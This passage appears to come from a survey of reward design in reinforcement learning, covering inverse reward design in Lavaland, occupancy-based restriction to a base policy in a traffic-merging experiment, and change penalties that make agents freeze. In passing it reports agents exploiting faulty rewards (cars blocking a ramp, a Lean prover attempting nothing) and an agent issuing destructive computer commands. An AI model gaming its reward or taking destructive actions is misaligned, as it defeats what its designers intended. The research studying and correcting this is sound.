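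They describe each path by a list of features φ, such as the number of steps on grass, and the reward by a weight for each feature. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, w a candidate for the true weights, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. The probability of the candidate is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ [exp(βwᵀφ̃)/Z(w)] P(w)

The term wᵀφ̃ is the true reward that the training behaviour would earn if w were correct. A larger β means more trust in the designer's skill. P(w) is the prior probability of w, and Z(w) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done under w. Candidate rewards that lead to the same behaviour in training remain about equally plausible, even if they differ elsewhere.

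Suppose a designer sets a change penalty, and a crash penalty of 10, using roads where nothing ever came close to a crash. A crash penalty of 1,000 would have produced the same driving on those roads, so the agent cannot infer which of the two the designer wants. In the earlier example, where braking incurs a penalty of 0.75, a car that uses the stated crash penalty of 10 brakes only when the risk of a crash exceeds 7.5%, while a car that plans for a penalty of 1,000 brakes when the risk exceeds 0.075%.

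The published tests used a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass, and forgets about lava because there is none in training. A robot that optimised the written reward often walked through lava in the test maps. One that considered many candidate rewards and planned for the worst of them at each step largely avoided it. The problem became harder when the robot saw the terrain through a classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

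This kind of caution can itself cause freezing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good. Worst-case planning needs a reference point for comparing rewards. If that point is the starting state, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. They call this desirable, which it is in an empty gridworld, but a car that stops on a busy road whenever it is unsure would be dangerous. In their tests, the average features from training worked best as the reference point. The method also requires solving many planning problems and assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the chosen features.

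*Correlated Proxies* proposes a remedy for a designer who has a policy that already behaves acceptably, such as a model of ordinary human driving. The agent optimises the written reward but loses reward for departing from this base policy. The departure is measured by occupancy, μ(s, a), which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a:

χ² = average over the new policy's experience of (μ_new(s, a)/μ_base(s, a) − 1)

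The agent maximises its return minus κ√χ², where κ is the strength of the restriction. In the paper's theory, κ = σ√(1 − r²), where, under the base policy, σ is the standard deviation of the written reward and r is its correlation with the true reward. The agent therefore gets more freedom when the written reward tracks the true one more closely.

For example, suppose a car is either moving or stopped, and the new policy keeps it stopped half the time. If the base policy stops 10% of the time, √χ² is about 1.3. If the base policy stops only 1% of the time, it is about 4.9. The penalty is therefore large when the agent often does something the base policy rarely does. Comparing only the two policies' choices in each state can miss this, because small changes in individual choices can add up to a long wait.

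The traffic experiment used the merging road where cars had learned to block the ramp. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training method | True reward |
|---|---|
| Written reward without restriction | −57.38 |
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Written reward, restricted by action choices | −1.29 |
| Written reward, restricted by occupancy | −1.15 |
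| True reward | −0.93 |

The occupancy restriction achieved about 84% of the possible improvement over the base policy. That figure is for the best restriction strength tried, which a designer could not pick in the same way without knowing the true reward. The fault in the written reward was its use of average speed, so the experiment does not show that the method would correct a heavy change penalty.

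The base policy also limits how well this remedy works. If the base policy hesitates, the restriction penalizes the agent for not hesitating. If the base policy has never swerved hard, μ_base is zero for that action, and the agent would face an infinite penalty for its first emergency swerve. The base policy therefore needs to include emergency manoeuvres, even if only rarely.

### Keeping a strong task reward

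A change penalty discourages the agent from acting, so the task reward has to be large enough to outweigh it. Doubling the task reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty weight λ. The timing of the reward also matters, because if it comes only at the end of a long task, an untrained agent receives almost nothing but penalties.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a language model to prove theorems in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. In the extreme case, the model lost reward for each step that Lean rejected and received no reward for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero on all three random seeds. The easiest way to avoid rejected steps is to attempt none. When Li and Shi added a reward for progress, two of the three runs still collapsed, and the third reached a 100% success rate.

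These penalties were for forbidden actions, not for change. An agent penalised for change and given no other reward should behave the same way, since it does best by never changing anything. But keeping a reward for success is a less reliable remedy when the penalty is on change. In another experiment, Li and Shi kept that reward and penalised destructive computer commands. Such commands fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, the agent took about three times as many productive actions, and its low success rate did not change significantly. However, tasks seldom require destructive commands, while most require some change, so a heavy enough change penalty can make an agent freeze even when it is also rewarded for the task.

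Li and Shi recommend penalising specific bad actions that a program can verify, and never a lack of progress. They also reward the correct alternative and show the agent a few examples of it. For a driving agent, this would mean penalising needless swerves and rewarding smooth overtaking, instead of penalising every lane change. A progress reward can also help an agent that rarely finishes its task. Potential-based shaping provides such a reward without changing which policies are best. The guiding potential in the simulated crowds went further and made walking worthwhile.

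### Remedies for each side effect

In the table, "theory" means that the remedy follows from calculations like those above, but no published experiment has tested it on a change penalty.

| Side effect | Remedies | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late reaction | Penalise reversals only; suspend the penalty in emergencies, with a charge per alarm; leave braking free of rate limits | Theory |
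| Freezing because it is optimal | Lower the weight; add a tolerance band; reward progress | Theory for the weight and band; good evidence from simulated crowds for rewarding progress |
| Freezing because learning failed | Learn the task first, then ramp up the weight | Moderate: gains with simulated robots and crowds, but few seeds and one negative study |
| Staying behind a slow leader | Limit the number of lane changes instead of pricing them | Weak to moderate: one simulated highway |
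| Tracking and approach | Penalise the agent's own motion instead of relative state | Theory |
| Refusing to yield | Do not penalise braking when there is a risk of a crash | Theory |
| Detours to avoid slowing down | Include direction in the speed term, or penalise energy use | Weak: analysis of rewards for simulated crowds |
| Interference and offsetting | Use the stepwise baseline | Good in small gridworlds; no direct test in larger environments |
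| Faults the designer did not foresee | Plan for uncertainty about the reward; limit departure from a trusted policy | Moderate in gridworlds and simulated traffic, but for other kinds of reward fault |
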